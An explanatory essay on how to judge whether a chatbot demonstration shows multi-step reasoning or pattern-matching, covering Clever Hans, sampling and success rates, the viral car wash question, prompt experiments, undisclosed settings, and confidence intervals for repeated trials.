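# How to tell multi-step reasoning from pattern-matching when the evidence is a chatbot demonstration

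## What a right answer can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chatbot is a language model that a company has set up to hold conversations. Since ChatGPT came into wide use at the beginning of 2023, people have argued about whether such programs reason, often by pointing to demonstrations. A demonstration is one published conversation or screenshot that someone offers as evidence of what a model can or cannot do, such as a chatbot solving a riddle or failing at a sum that a child could do.

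A chatbot can produce the same answer by multi-step reasoning or by pattern-matching, and the dispute is over which it used. In multi-step reasoning, it reaches the answer through intermediate results, each of which depends on earlier ones and on the facts of the problem. In pattern-matching, it produces an answer based on the problem's resemblance to training text, without working out what this particular problem requires.

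### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, which software first cuts into tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. The model gets a run of tokens and has to predict the next one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The result, as Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes it, is a program that estimates

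P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it.

To answer a question, the program computes these probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots usually pick by sampling, which means they draw at random but more probable tokens come up more often. Suppose a model is about to produce a number and gives "9" a probability of 0.7 and "8" a probability of 0.2. Of ten people who ask the same question, about seven will see 9 and about two will see 8, and any of them may post a screenshot. The success rate, meaning the share of independent attempts at the same question that the model gets right, is more informative than any one screenshot.

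We can know that a model predicts tokens without knowing how it arrives at its predictions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. Each network contained both a general method of adding and a store of memorised sums. The memorised sums interfered with the general method until further training removed them.

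A model that must answer at once has to do all its work in a single pass through the network, which is too little for many problems with sequential steps, according to theoretical results that Millière and Rathkopf cite. The model can get round this limit by writing intermediate steps first, because each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. At first users had to ask for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that such prompts improved results on arithmetic and symbolic problems, and that developers later trained models to write traces unprompted by having them generate many candidates, checking the result of each, and making the successful ones more probable. Many chatbots now have a thinking mode, a setting in which the model writes a long trace before it answers. *Mid-Think* (2026)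 observes that in the thinking models of two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen3, the trace sits between special tags and commonly opens with "Okay" or "Alright".

A model can reach a correct answer after writing invalid steps, so its trace may not record how it got the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) trained models from scratch on formally verified traces, and the models still sometimes wrote invalid steps before correct solutions. Other models, trained on traces that had nothing to do with the problem at hand, did about as well. These were purpose-built models rather than commercial chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a product.

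### One word problem and six ways to get it right

Take a problem of the kind that people post:

*A bus leaves the depot with 18 passengers. At the first stop a third of them get off and 6 people get on. At the second stop half of the passengers on board get off. How many are left?*

Write *a* for the number on board after the first stop and *b* for the number after the second:

a = 18 − 18/3 + 6 = 18

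b = a − a/2 = 9

A chatbot that replies "9" may have derived the answer, through *a* or something equivalent. The exact problem and its answer may instead have been in the training text, which is known as contamination. Or the model may have adapted a remembered solution to a similar problem. Bus problems are common in school workbooks, and a method that subtracts a fraction, adds the newcomers and halves the total needs only new numbers. Kambhampati calls this kind of adaptation approximate retrieval. Mitchell stresses in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, that approximate retrieval does not require the model to have seen the exact question.

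The bus problem is also flawed because a model can answer it with a shortcut, a cue or default that gives the right answer to some questions without the intended reasoning. Six people get off at the first stop and six get on, so a model that skipped that stop and halved the first number in the question would also reply "9". The remaining explanations for a right answer are luck and help. With luck, a single sample may happen to be right. With help, the questioner may have written "are you sure?" until 9 appeared, or the chatbot may have used a calculator or a web search.

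These explanations predict the same answer to the original question but different answers when someone changes it. If the bus starts with 30 passengers, the right answer becomes 13. If the original numbers stay the same but only half of the people who boarded at the first stop get off at the second, the right answer is 18 − 3 = 15.

| How the model got 9 | Same question again | Bus starts with 30 (right answer: 13) | Half of the first-stop boarders get off (right answer: 15) |
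|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered the exact problem | 9 | probably 9 | probably 9 |
| Adapted a similar solution | 9 | 13 | 9, if the old recipe halves everyone |
| Shortcut: halved the first number | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Luck | right only some of the time | right only some of the time | right only some of the time |
| Questioner or tool helped | 9 while the help lasts | 13 while the help lasts | 15 while the help lasts |
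| Derived it | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Changing the starting number exposes a chatbot that memorised the answer or used a shortcut, but one that adapts a recipe well still passes. Only changing a fact distinguishes adapting from deriving, and even that test fails if the altered version was also in the training text. A chatbot that derives its answers can still get some wrong, because it can make a mistake at any step.

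Real models mix recall, a preference for probable wording, and rule-following, and their errors can reveal the mixture. Mitchell (2024), in *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, reports an experiment by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy on shift ciphers, codes that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. If a model recites from memory, it should be more accurate on ciphers that are more common in the training text. If it favours probable wording, it should do better when the correct output is an ordinary sentence. If it follows the rule exactly, it should be right at every shift, but if it occasionally slips, its accuracy should fall as the number of steps grows.

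The researchers tested models of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with prompts that asked for step-by-step working. Accuracy was higher for very small and very large shifts. This fits a process with occasional errors at each step, because a shift of 25 is the same as one step backwards. Accuracy was also much higher at 13, the shift that puzzle forums use to hide spoilers. Further tests showed a bias towards probable wording. Together, the results suggest that reasoning, memorisation and the probability of the wording all affected the answers, so asking only whether the models had memorised or reasoned would have missed most of these effects.

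A wrong answer, such as 12, also has several possible explanations, which further tests can help separate. If the chatbot can't do such problems at all, it should fail on most versions, whatever the setting. If the answer was an unlucky sample, most repeats will be correct. If the model had no room to work through the steps, thinking mode should fix the error. If it confused the problem with a familiar one, its wrong answers should mostly match the familiar problem's answer.

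Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that answered wrongly when it had too few processing steps. The model was an experimental one whose number of internal steps researchers can adjust. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks because "the ____ were too big". Its top choice was "jars" with few steps and "glow sticks" with more. The model and the sentence were the same in both settings, and a screenshot of either answer would have been genuine.

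### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which a screenshot of a right answer shows, from competence, which people infer from it. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics can perform badly despite having it.

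A demonstration shows a chatbot's performance on a task, but the caption is nearly always about competence, the underlying ability. Hu (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *AI Model Evaluation*, points out that researchers can measure an ability only indirectly, through some task, and that the inference can fail in either direction, since models pass tests by means other than the ability in question and fail them because of incidental demands. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion about a single test, whether the model passes or fails. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are much readier to doubt a model's successes than its failures. People who share screenshots of chatbot blunders as if they needed no checking have the same bias, while enthusiasts are readier to doubt the failures.

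Half a century ago, in *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell looked back on their Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that found proofs in symbolic logic. They regarded its success as "only a first step" towards a theory of human thinking. It showed that a few simple processes were enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether people use those processes. They remarked that predicting a rabbit will come out of the hat does not explain how it got there. So they looked for other evidence, such as whether the order of the problems affected the program in the same way it affected people.

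They also pointed out that an adaptive problem-solver does what the task requires, so its behaviour mostly reveals the structure of the task. Its own make-up shows when a task pushes it to its limits. By that reasoning, a chatbot's correct answer to an easy bus problem is weak evidence about how the chatbot works, since nearly any reasonable method gives 9.

### The horse that answered correctly

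The best-known case of right answers being wrongly explained is Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, spent four years teaching him by methods like those of an elementary school. Hans tapped a hoof to answer questions about multiplication, calendar dates, spelling and musical notes. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick.

In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a report on the horse. They had asked a narrow question, whether the questioner was intentionally helping Hans, and concluded that no such tricks were involved. They also thought they could rule out unintentional signs of the kinds then familiar, and they called for a serious investigation. They did not conclude that Hans could think, but much of the public read the report that way,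 and retellings still do. In the write-up of her keynote, Mitchell says a 1904 study declared the horse's abilities genuine.

The serious investigation began that October under Stumpf, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst conducted the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the main control, which was to run each kind of test both with a questioner who knew the answer and with nobody present who knew it. When Hans had to tap a written number, he was right in 98% of 42 tests where the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 where no one did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result.

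Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found the cue. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They did not know they were doing it. Pfungst learned to make the movements on purpose and could then get any answer he liked from Hans without asking a question.

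Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests with them the experimenters could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He was right in 72% of these doubtful cases. Anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that the horse did not need to see anybody, and several observers reported that. In the calendar tests, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right when the questioner did not know the answers, but Pfungst noticed that the horse's keeper was standing by and happened to know those four. Stumpf's final report of December 1904 warned that "statements based solely upon memory, without specific report of experimental conditions, prove nothing".

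A chatbot can pick up cues from what the questioner writes. Kambhampati uses the name Clever Hans for conversations in which a person who knows the solution keeps prompting until the model produces it. The model guesses and the person rejects the bad guesses, so the person deserves the credit for the final answer. Kambhampati suggests asking what would happen if the questioner did not know the answer either, which is what Pfungst tested in his main control with the horse.

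### What should count as reasoning

People who agree about all the experiments may still disagree about what "reasoning" means. Mitchell (2024) uses the word to cover deduction, analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. Reasoning in this sense often chains several inferences together, and it has to be general, so someone who can reason about addition can do any sum, not just 23 + 37. She therefore asks whether a system still succeeds when the details change but the underlying problem stays the same.

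Kambhampati asks for much the same and is blunter about what he expects to find. He compares benchmark questions to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something when it was first asked but now shows who has studied the question banks. His group gave GPT-4 planning problems about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30% of them. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, its performance collapsed, while ordinary planning software was unaffected. GPT-4 is an old model now, so the result doesn't show how its successors would do, but the same test can be run on them.

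Millière and Rathkopf worry about a different mistake, which is to treat any departure from the human way of solving a problem as proof that the ability is not real. They call this mechanistic chauvinism. On their view, a network that has learned a general algorithm for addition can add, even if no person uses that algorithm, but a giant table of memorised sums cannot, because it has no answer for a sum that is not in the table.

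Both camps make generality the test, but they disagree about which changes to a problem are fair. In 2023 Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people on puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become?". Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models they tested did substantially worse, while people did about as well as before. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly without a programming tool, so the models might have failed at counting rather than analogy. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. It could be tested by doing the counting for the model and seeing whether its performance on the analogies improves.

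In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave common-sense problems about everyday situations to 46 language models and two groups of people, and found similar patterns of response in both. Inside the models, mechanisms sensitive to the particular content produced this similarity more than abstract ones did. They conclude that everyday causal reasoning leans heavily on pattern-matching in people too. If so, an error that depends on the story used to present a problem does not by itself show that a model isn't reasoning, although everyday judgments are very different from multi-step arithmetic. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further and argues that imitating the steps of human thought is a kind of reasoning in its own right, because it can yield new information. That test seems too generous, since Valmeekam and Kambhampati's models also wrote out steps,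 some of them irrelevant to the problem.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) places pattern-matching and step-by-step reasoning at opposite ends of a spectrum, according to how much earlier text each next token depends on. In the bus problem, once the solver has written "18 on board" after the first stop, it needs only the question and that total to continue. Nadgir and colleagues call such a summary a state. If training text often states its intermediate results, a model can learn the short moves from one state to the next and join them into chains longer than any it has seen. If the text leaves them out, the model has to match patterns across everything written so far. Their experiments, including one in which they trained a small model to solve equations, support this account. Frequent states made the model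 more accurate but also easier to derail by inserting a wrong move into its working, as one would expect if it really uses its intermediate results.

A working definition can draw on both sides. A model reasons through a given kind of multi-step problem, under given settings, to the extent that its success rate is high on problems it has not seen, holds steady when names and wording change, stays high when a small change in the facts alters the right answer, and falls no faster with added steps than occasional slips would explain. Where someone can examine or edit the working, a changed intermediate result should also change what comes after it. The method need not be human. Kambhampati could fairly object that a rich enough stock of recipes might pass all these tests without any principled procedure underneath, but the richer the stock has to be, the less it resembles the pattern-matching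 that critics had in mind. Under this definition, reasoning is a matter of degree and can vary with the problem, so a chatbot may meet the definition for buses with two stops but not for buses with forty.

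## Finding out what the demonstration tested

A success rate applies only to one model under one set of settings, and a screenshot shows few of those settings. It helps to find out which model and settings the questioner used before arguing about whether the chatbot reasoned.

A well-known case began in February 2026 with a post on the social network Mastodon. A user who posts as Kevin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to this post, which later drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

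The right answer takes two short steps. The car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and of the two options only driving gets it there. Walking is sensible advice for most errands 50 metres away, so a solver could go wrong by considering only the distance. All four answers were wrong, but "ChatGPT" and "Claude" are product names, and they don't identify which of each product's several models and settings were tested.

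### Which model answered, and how long it worked

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), paying subscribers have had GPT-6 Sol at most settings since October, and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro setting. People on the free and Go plans get GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna for those two plans, so even a careful user may not know which model replied. ChatGPT may also switch to another model when subscribers use up their allowance for thinking.

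The date of a demonstration matters because models are withdrawn. ChatGPT offered GPT-5.2 in February but removed it on 12 June, according to *ChatGPT Models Explained* (Leviim, 2026). Anyone who puts the car wash question to ChatGPT now is testing a different model, so a right answer today does not refute a screenshot from February. Programmers can specify a dated version of a model when they send questions through an API, an interface between their software and the model. Jo recorded the full name of the Claude model used in the experiments, but forgot to note which version of DeepSeek had helped with a prediction beforehand.

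The same model can also spend more or less time thinking. Until September 2026, ChatGPT could move Plus and Pro subscribers from its fast setting, Instant, to a thinking setting without being asked. Business accounts can still have this feature, and ChatGPT still makes such switches for safety reasons on any plan. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in 2025 that this routing works message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025), so two replies in one conversation may come from different models.

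Older screenshots are hard to interpret for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from mid-2026, warned that when Instant passed a request to Thinking, the trace did not always appear if the reasoning was brief, so a reply with no visible trace may still have had one. GPT-6 can begin to answer while it is still thinking and then add to the answer, so a screenshot taken too early may show only the first part.

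### What the chatbot read besides the question

The company behind a chatbot usually puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with one, that Anthropic updates it from time to time, and that the updates do not apply to the API. The same Claude model can therefore receive different instructions in the app and through the API.

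Some of these instructions cover the riddles that people use as tests. In 2025 Claude's system prompt told the model to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, in case it was a new variant, and to number the letters when a user asked for a count. Willison (2025) reproduces both passages. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes them as hotfixes for well-known chatbot "gotchas", and Breunig (2025), in *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions*, concludes that Anthropic corrects a failure first in the system prompt and later when it trains the next model. If the Claude app passed a trick puzzle that year, the instruction may have helped, and the same model might have failed through the API.

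A company that publishes its system prompt may not publish all of it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published texts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a new instruction to keep answers brief. Fable 5.1 could also describe rules for ending a conversation that are missing from the published text. When Willison asked about them, its answer attributed them to additional blocks of instructions that also cover memory and web search.

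Users add hidden text of their own. ChatGPT can draw on stored memories and on custom instructions that the user may have forgotten writing. A temporary chat uses neither by default. Earlier turns of the conversation can also affect the answer, and a screenshot that starts partway through leaves them out.

Tools can also change the result. A chatbot that runs code can use it to do the arithmetic in a bus problem. One that searches the web can now find pages that explain the car wash question and may get its answer from them. Using tools is fair if the claim is about what the product can do for a customer, but not if the claim is that the model worked out the answer itself.

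### One question under six prompts

Jo measured how much the text surrounding a question can affect a chatbot's answer. Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people for job interviews, and had noticed that it answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots answered "walk". InterviewMate adds several layers of instructions and information to each question, and Jo wanted to know which layer changed the answer.

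The experiment used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, through the API. Jo changed the distance to 100 metres to match an existing set of tests, and asked the question 20 times under each of six conditions. In the first, the model received only the question. The second gave it the role of an expert adviser. The other four kept the role and added different combinations of three things:

- facts about an invented user, Sarah, who is at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway;
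- background about why the car needs washing;
- STAR, a framework from interview training that told the model to go through the situation, the task, the action and the result.

Whenever the first answer was wrong or unclear, Jo sent a follow-up: "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

| What the model received with the question | Right at first | Put right after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
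| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and facts about Sarah | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Role, STAR and facts about Sarah | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Role, STAR, facts and background | 20 of 20 | none needed |

A screenshot from the first row would suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot solve the problem, while a screenshot from the last row would suggest that it can.

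STAR contains nothing about cars, yet it helped far more than the facts about Sarah, which included everything the model needed. Jo attributes this to the framework making the model write down the goal before recommending anything. In all 17 successful replies in the fourth row, the line about the task was mainly about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it was about getting the person there. This fits the way models generate text, since a goal they have already written influences the tokens that follow.

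Twenty trials are enough to support the large differences but not the small ones. Jo credits the facts about Sarah with 10 percentage points on top of STAR, and the background with 5 more. Those gains amount to two answers and one answer out of twenty, which chance could easily produce.

Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every reply that discussed both as ambiguous. It gave a success rate of 0% in every condition that Jo had run by then, which wrongly suggested that no prompt made any difference. The second program searched for recommendations, such as "should drive". It also had to remove the asterisks that mark bold type, because they broke up those phrases.

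### The same instruction inside a longer prompt

In March 2026 Jo asked InterviewMate the car wash question again and got a wrong answer. It was a stored reply, not a language model's output, because a bug had matched "should I walk or drive" with "tell me about yourself", which has the same number of characters. After Jo fixed the bugs, the language model answered the question and recommended walking.

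*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) investigates why, using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in all 20 trials with the first study's short prompt, which was about ten lines long and built around STAR, and in all 100 trials of a second run. InterviewMate's own prompt contained the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. With that prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials when the user's profile described one job candidate, and in 6 of 20 when it described another.

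Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before working through the problem. In a separate manual trial, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, noted that the car has to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. A scorer who read only the first line would mark this reply wrong, although its final recommendation is correct.

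Some replies also gave the right answer without the right reason, or the reverse. Of the six correct replies with the long prompt, only two mentioned that the car has to be there, as far as Jo's scoring program could detect. Five other replies mentioned it but did not clearly recommend driving.

One independent researcher ran both studies, testing two Claude models on one question. In the follow-up, Jo's choice of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also switched off thinking mode, so the results do not show how Sonnet 4.6 performs when it thinks first. More seriously, Jo never gave Sonnet 4.6 the long prompt without STAR, or the question on its own. Without those tests, nobody can tell how much STAR contributed in the long prompt, though it plainly did not fix the model's performance there. The prompts also differed in more than length, because the long one told the model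 to play a job candidate and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words.

Results on a single question can swing from 0% to 100% depending on the settings, so a demonstration with undisclosed settings can't support a general claim about a model.

### How questioners help without noticing

In Jo's first study, Claude corrected 19 of its 20 wrong answers to the bare question after the follow-up. This was almost inevitable, because the follow-up supplies the missing step by pointing out that walking is a problem and hinting at why. Jo acknowledges that it is leading and suggests that "Are you sure?" would have been a better test. If someone had posted only the end of one of these conversations, readers would have seen Claude correctly explaining why the owner must drive.

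Even "Are you sure?" helps if the questioner asks it only after wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot has no information about car washes and switches between "walk" and "drive" whenever anyone challenges it. If the questioner challenges "walk" and accepts "drive", every conversation will end with the right answer, but only because the questioner already knows which one is right.

Clever Hans's questioners did much the same when they moved their heads at the right count, and Kambhampati compares this kind of prompting to theirs. He suggests asking whether a person or a program writes the follow-ups, who certifies that the final answer is correct, and whether the follow-ups add knowledge about the problem or merely urge the model to try again. Jo's follow-up came from a program, which is in its favour, but it fails on the third question because it added knowledge about the problem.

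Kambhampati would rather have a separate, reliable program check each answer and send the follow-ups. He warns against leaving the checking to the model. In two studies by his group, GPT-4-era models did worse when they criticised their own answers, because they rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones.

People who collect chatbot blunders can make the same mistake in reverse, by challenging right answers until the chatbot abandons one. Questioners on both sides should set the number of turns in advance, send the same neutral follow-up after right and wrong answers, and report the first answer separately.

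### How a test can hide an ability

Some failures result from ambiguous questions. The car wash question doesn't say where the car is, so an overly literal reader could suppose that it is already at the car wash. The wording also changed as the question spread. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* gives a version in which the car wash is 40 metres "from my home", which at least establishes where the owner starts. Jo's data count against ambiguity as a full explanation, though it is a reasonable objection. Even when the model was told that Sarah was at home and that her car was in the driveway, it gave the wrong answer, or no clear one, 14 times out of 20.

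Other failures come from how a question is asked. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it measures. A small child may understand a story and still fail a test about it because the test also requires remembering several things or holding back a first response. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

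They tested each ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other. To test how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, they read off the probability it gave the true word. In the more demanding version, they first asked, "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?", which also requires the model to understand a question about language. They made a similar comparison for judgments of grammar. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared writing out an answer with choosing between given answers. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the answer that first comes to mind is $3.

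The more demanding method generally gave lower scores. The gap was significantly larger for smaller models in three of the four areas, the exception being problems like the one about the coat. The researchers also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and both abilities showed up earlier with the easier method. Failing the harder version of a test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the model is small.

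These models were not trained as chatbots, and Hu and Frank did not let them write out their reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current products. But their distinction is still useful for judging a screenshot. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the numbers in a story adds a task demand. In a test of multi-step reasoning, requiring the answer to come first or fit in 30 words also adds a task demand.

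What counts as a task demand depends on the claim. If the claim is that a chatbot can't subtract, the story is an extra demand. If the claim is that it misses facts people take for granted, as with the car wash, then the test is whether it can find the unstated fact, and a questioner who supplies that fact is no longer testing this. STAR and Jo's follow-up both raised the number of right answers, but STAR's wording would be the same for any question, while the follow-up only makes sense for this one. The STAR result is therefore fair evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could find the missing step when it had to state its goal, while the replies to the follow-up show only that it could accept a strong hint.

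### What a demonstration has to disclose

A screenshot without these details may be perfectly honest, but it supports only a narrow claim, such as that some version of ChatGPT once produced this reply. A link to the full conversation is better, though not always complete: OpenAI's release notes mention that shared snapshots from Codex, its coding agent, leave out the agent's use of tools. To make a demonstration usable as evidence, its author should give:

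- the product or API, the exact model, the subscription plan and the date;
- the thinking level, and whether the product could switch models or levels by itself;
- the tools that were available, and any that the chatbot used;
- the system prompt if the author wrote it, and whether memory or custom instructions were on;
- the whole conversation as text, from the first message, including every follow-up;
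- the answer that the author counts as right, the reason it is right, and the rule for scoring replies that hedge or change course.

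## Repeating the question and allowing for luck and selection

Even with all these details, a demonstration is still one answer from a program that picks its words partly at random, and somebody chose to post it. How much it proves depends on how often a chatbot that only matches patterns would have given the same answer.

### How much one answer proves

Suppose a chatbot that reasons would get a certain question right 90% of the time, allowing for slips, and a pattern-matcher would get it right 70% of the time because the familiar answer happens to fit. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a right answer it is

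0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29.

The updated odds are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely, odds of 1 to 1, should move to 1.29 to 1 after seeing the screenshot, which raises their probability that the chatbot reasons from 50% to 56%.

If the familiar answer to a question is wrong, so that the pattern-matcher succeeds only 10% of the time, the ratio becomes 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the same person should move from 50% to 90%. The chatbot succeeded in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of question. A sceptic who started at 10% would reach only 50%, so two sensible people can see the same good demonstration and still disagree.

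The same calculation applies to wrong answers. On the easier question, a reasoner fails 10% of the time and a pattern-matcher 30%. If we start with a 50% probability that the chatbot is reasoning, a failure lowers it to 25%, which is a larger change than a success would produce.

Nobody knows these percentages exactly, but readers can often estimate how well a chatbot without the ability would do. For instance, a chatbot that halves the first number always gets the original bus problem right and always gets it wrong when the bus starts with 30 passengers. A right answer is therefore evidence against that shortcut only in the second version.

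When a question offers two options, random guessing is right half the time. One right answer can therefore at most double the odds that the model isn't guessing, which takes the probability from 50% to 67% if the odds started even. Repeating the question soon rules out random guessing, which gets ten in a row right about once in 1,024 tries, but it can't rule out a bias. A model biased towards driving will answer the car wash question correctly every time.

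Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found a model of roughly this kind. They measured the probabilities that seven openly available models assigned to "walk" and "drive", and six favoured walking to the car wash. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six phrasings of the question. But it only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, and its answer to the car wash question still shifted with the distance, which should make no difference when the car has to be there. Someone who scored only the original question would have concluded that this model had accounted for the hidden requirement.

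### What ten attempts add

A tester can estimate a success rate by asking the question in a series of new conversations, with memory off and the settings unchanged, and counting every attempt. The tester should fix the number of attempts in advance, because someone who keeps trying until the chatbot succeeds will always have a success to report.

A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely the attempts estimate the success rate. Over repeated use, the method for calculating it produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. In the exact version, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, the lower end is the success rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would occur only 2.5% of the time. With ten right answers out of ten, the lower end is the value of *p* for which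 p¹⁰ = 0.025, or about 69%.

| Right answers | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

A single success is compatible with almost any success rate. Seven right answers out of ten could come from a chatbot that is usually wrong or from one that is rarely wrong. Showing that a chatbot is right at least 96% of the time takes a run like Jo's, with 100 right answers out of 100, and even that result applies only to one question under one prompt.

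Many spreadsheets and papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of attempts. It fails badly for small samples: after ten successes in ten attempts, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They consider the exact interval too wide and prefer the Wilson interval, which gives 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. Either interval is adequate for judging a screenshot.

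Repeating a question is also useful only if the answers can vary. At a temperature of 0 the model always picks its most probable token, so ten attempts may produce little more than the same answer ten times. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum discussion about an OpenAI model from 2020, pointed out that some widely shared failures arose this way. The model repeated the same wrong answer at temperature 0, although sampling several answers and ranking them would nearly always have found the right one.

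### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

The car wash question started with four screenshots and soon got a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that the software company Opper put the question to 53 models through their APIs, with no system prompt. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Opper had an interest in finding models unreliable, because it sells access to models as well as tools for supplying them with context, and the article recommends those tools as a remedy. The company did make the full data available for download.

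Opper asked each of the 53 models once, and 11 answered correctly. It then asked each model ten more times. Five answered correctly every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right between one and eight times, and 33 were never right.

For some models, a screenshot of the first run would have been misleading, because their results were very different when the question was repeated ten times. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, was right on the first run and then wrong all ten times. Each time it wrote much the same essay about the energy needed to produce a walker's food, and only the conclusion changed. Kimi K2.5 was right on the first run and then five times out of ten. Sonar Pro was also right on the first run, and then four times out of ten. GLM-4.7 was wrong on the first run and then right six times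 out of ten.

The overall success rate barely changed between rounds. It was 11 of 53, or 21%, in the first, and the scores in the second add up to 106 of 530, or 20%. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse in the second round, but the standard had become stricter, requiring ten out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 90% has only a 35% chance of meeting that standard, so a model can miss it and still be fairly reliable.

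A score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so the article also goes too far in describing the right answer as inaccessible to the 33 models that never gave it. One of the 33 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was usually right in Jo's first study once the prompt made it state its task. A high score doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be right, either. GLM-5 was right eight times out of ten, but in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, it recommended walking, along with 35 other models out of 49.

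Many people had objected that humans would fail the question too, so Opper had the survey company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people in the same two-option format. Of them, 71.5% chose driving. The sampling error is less than one percentage point, but the figure measures something different from a model's score, because Rapidata asked each person once, while Opper asked each model ten times. The survey results do not establish whether about seven in ten people would always get it right or everyone would get it right about seven times in ten.

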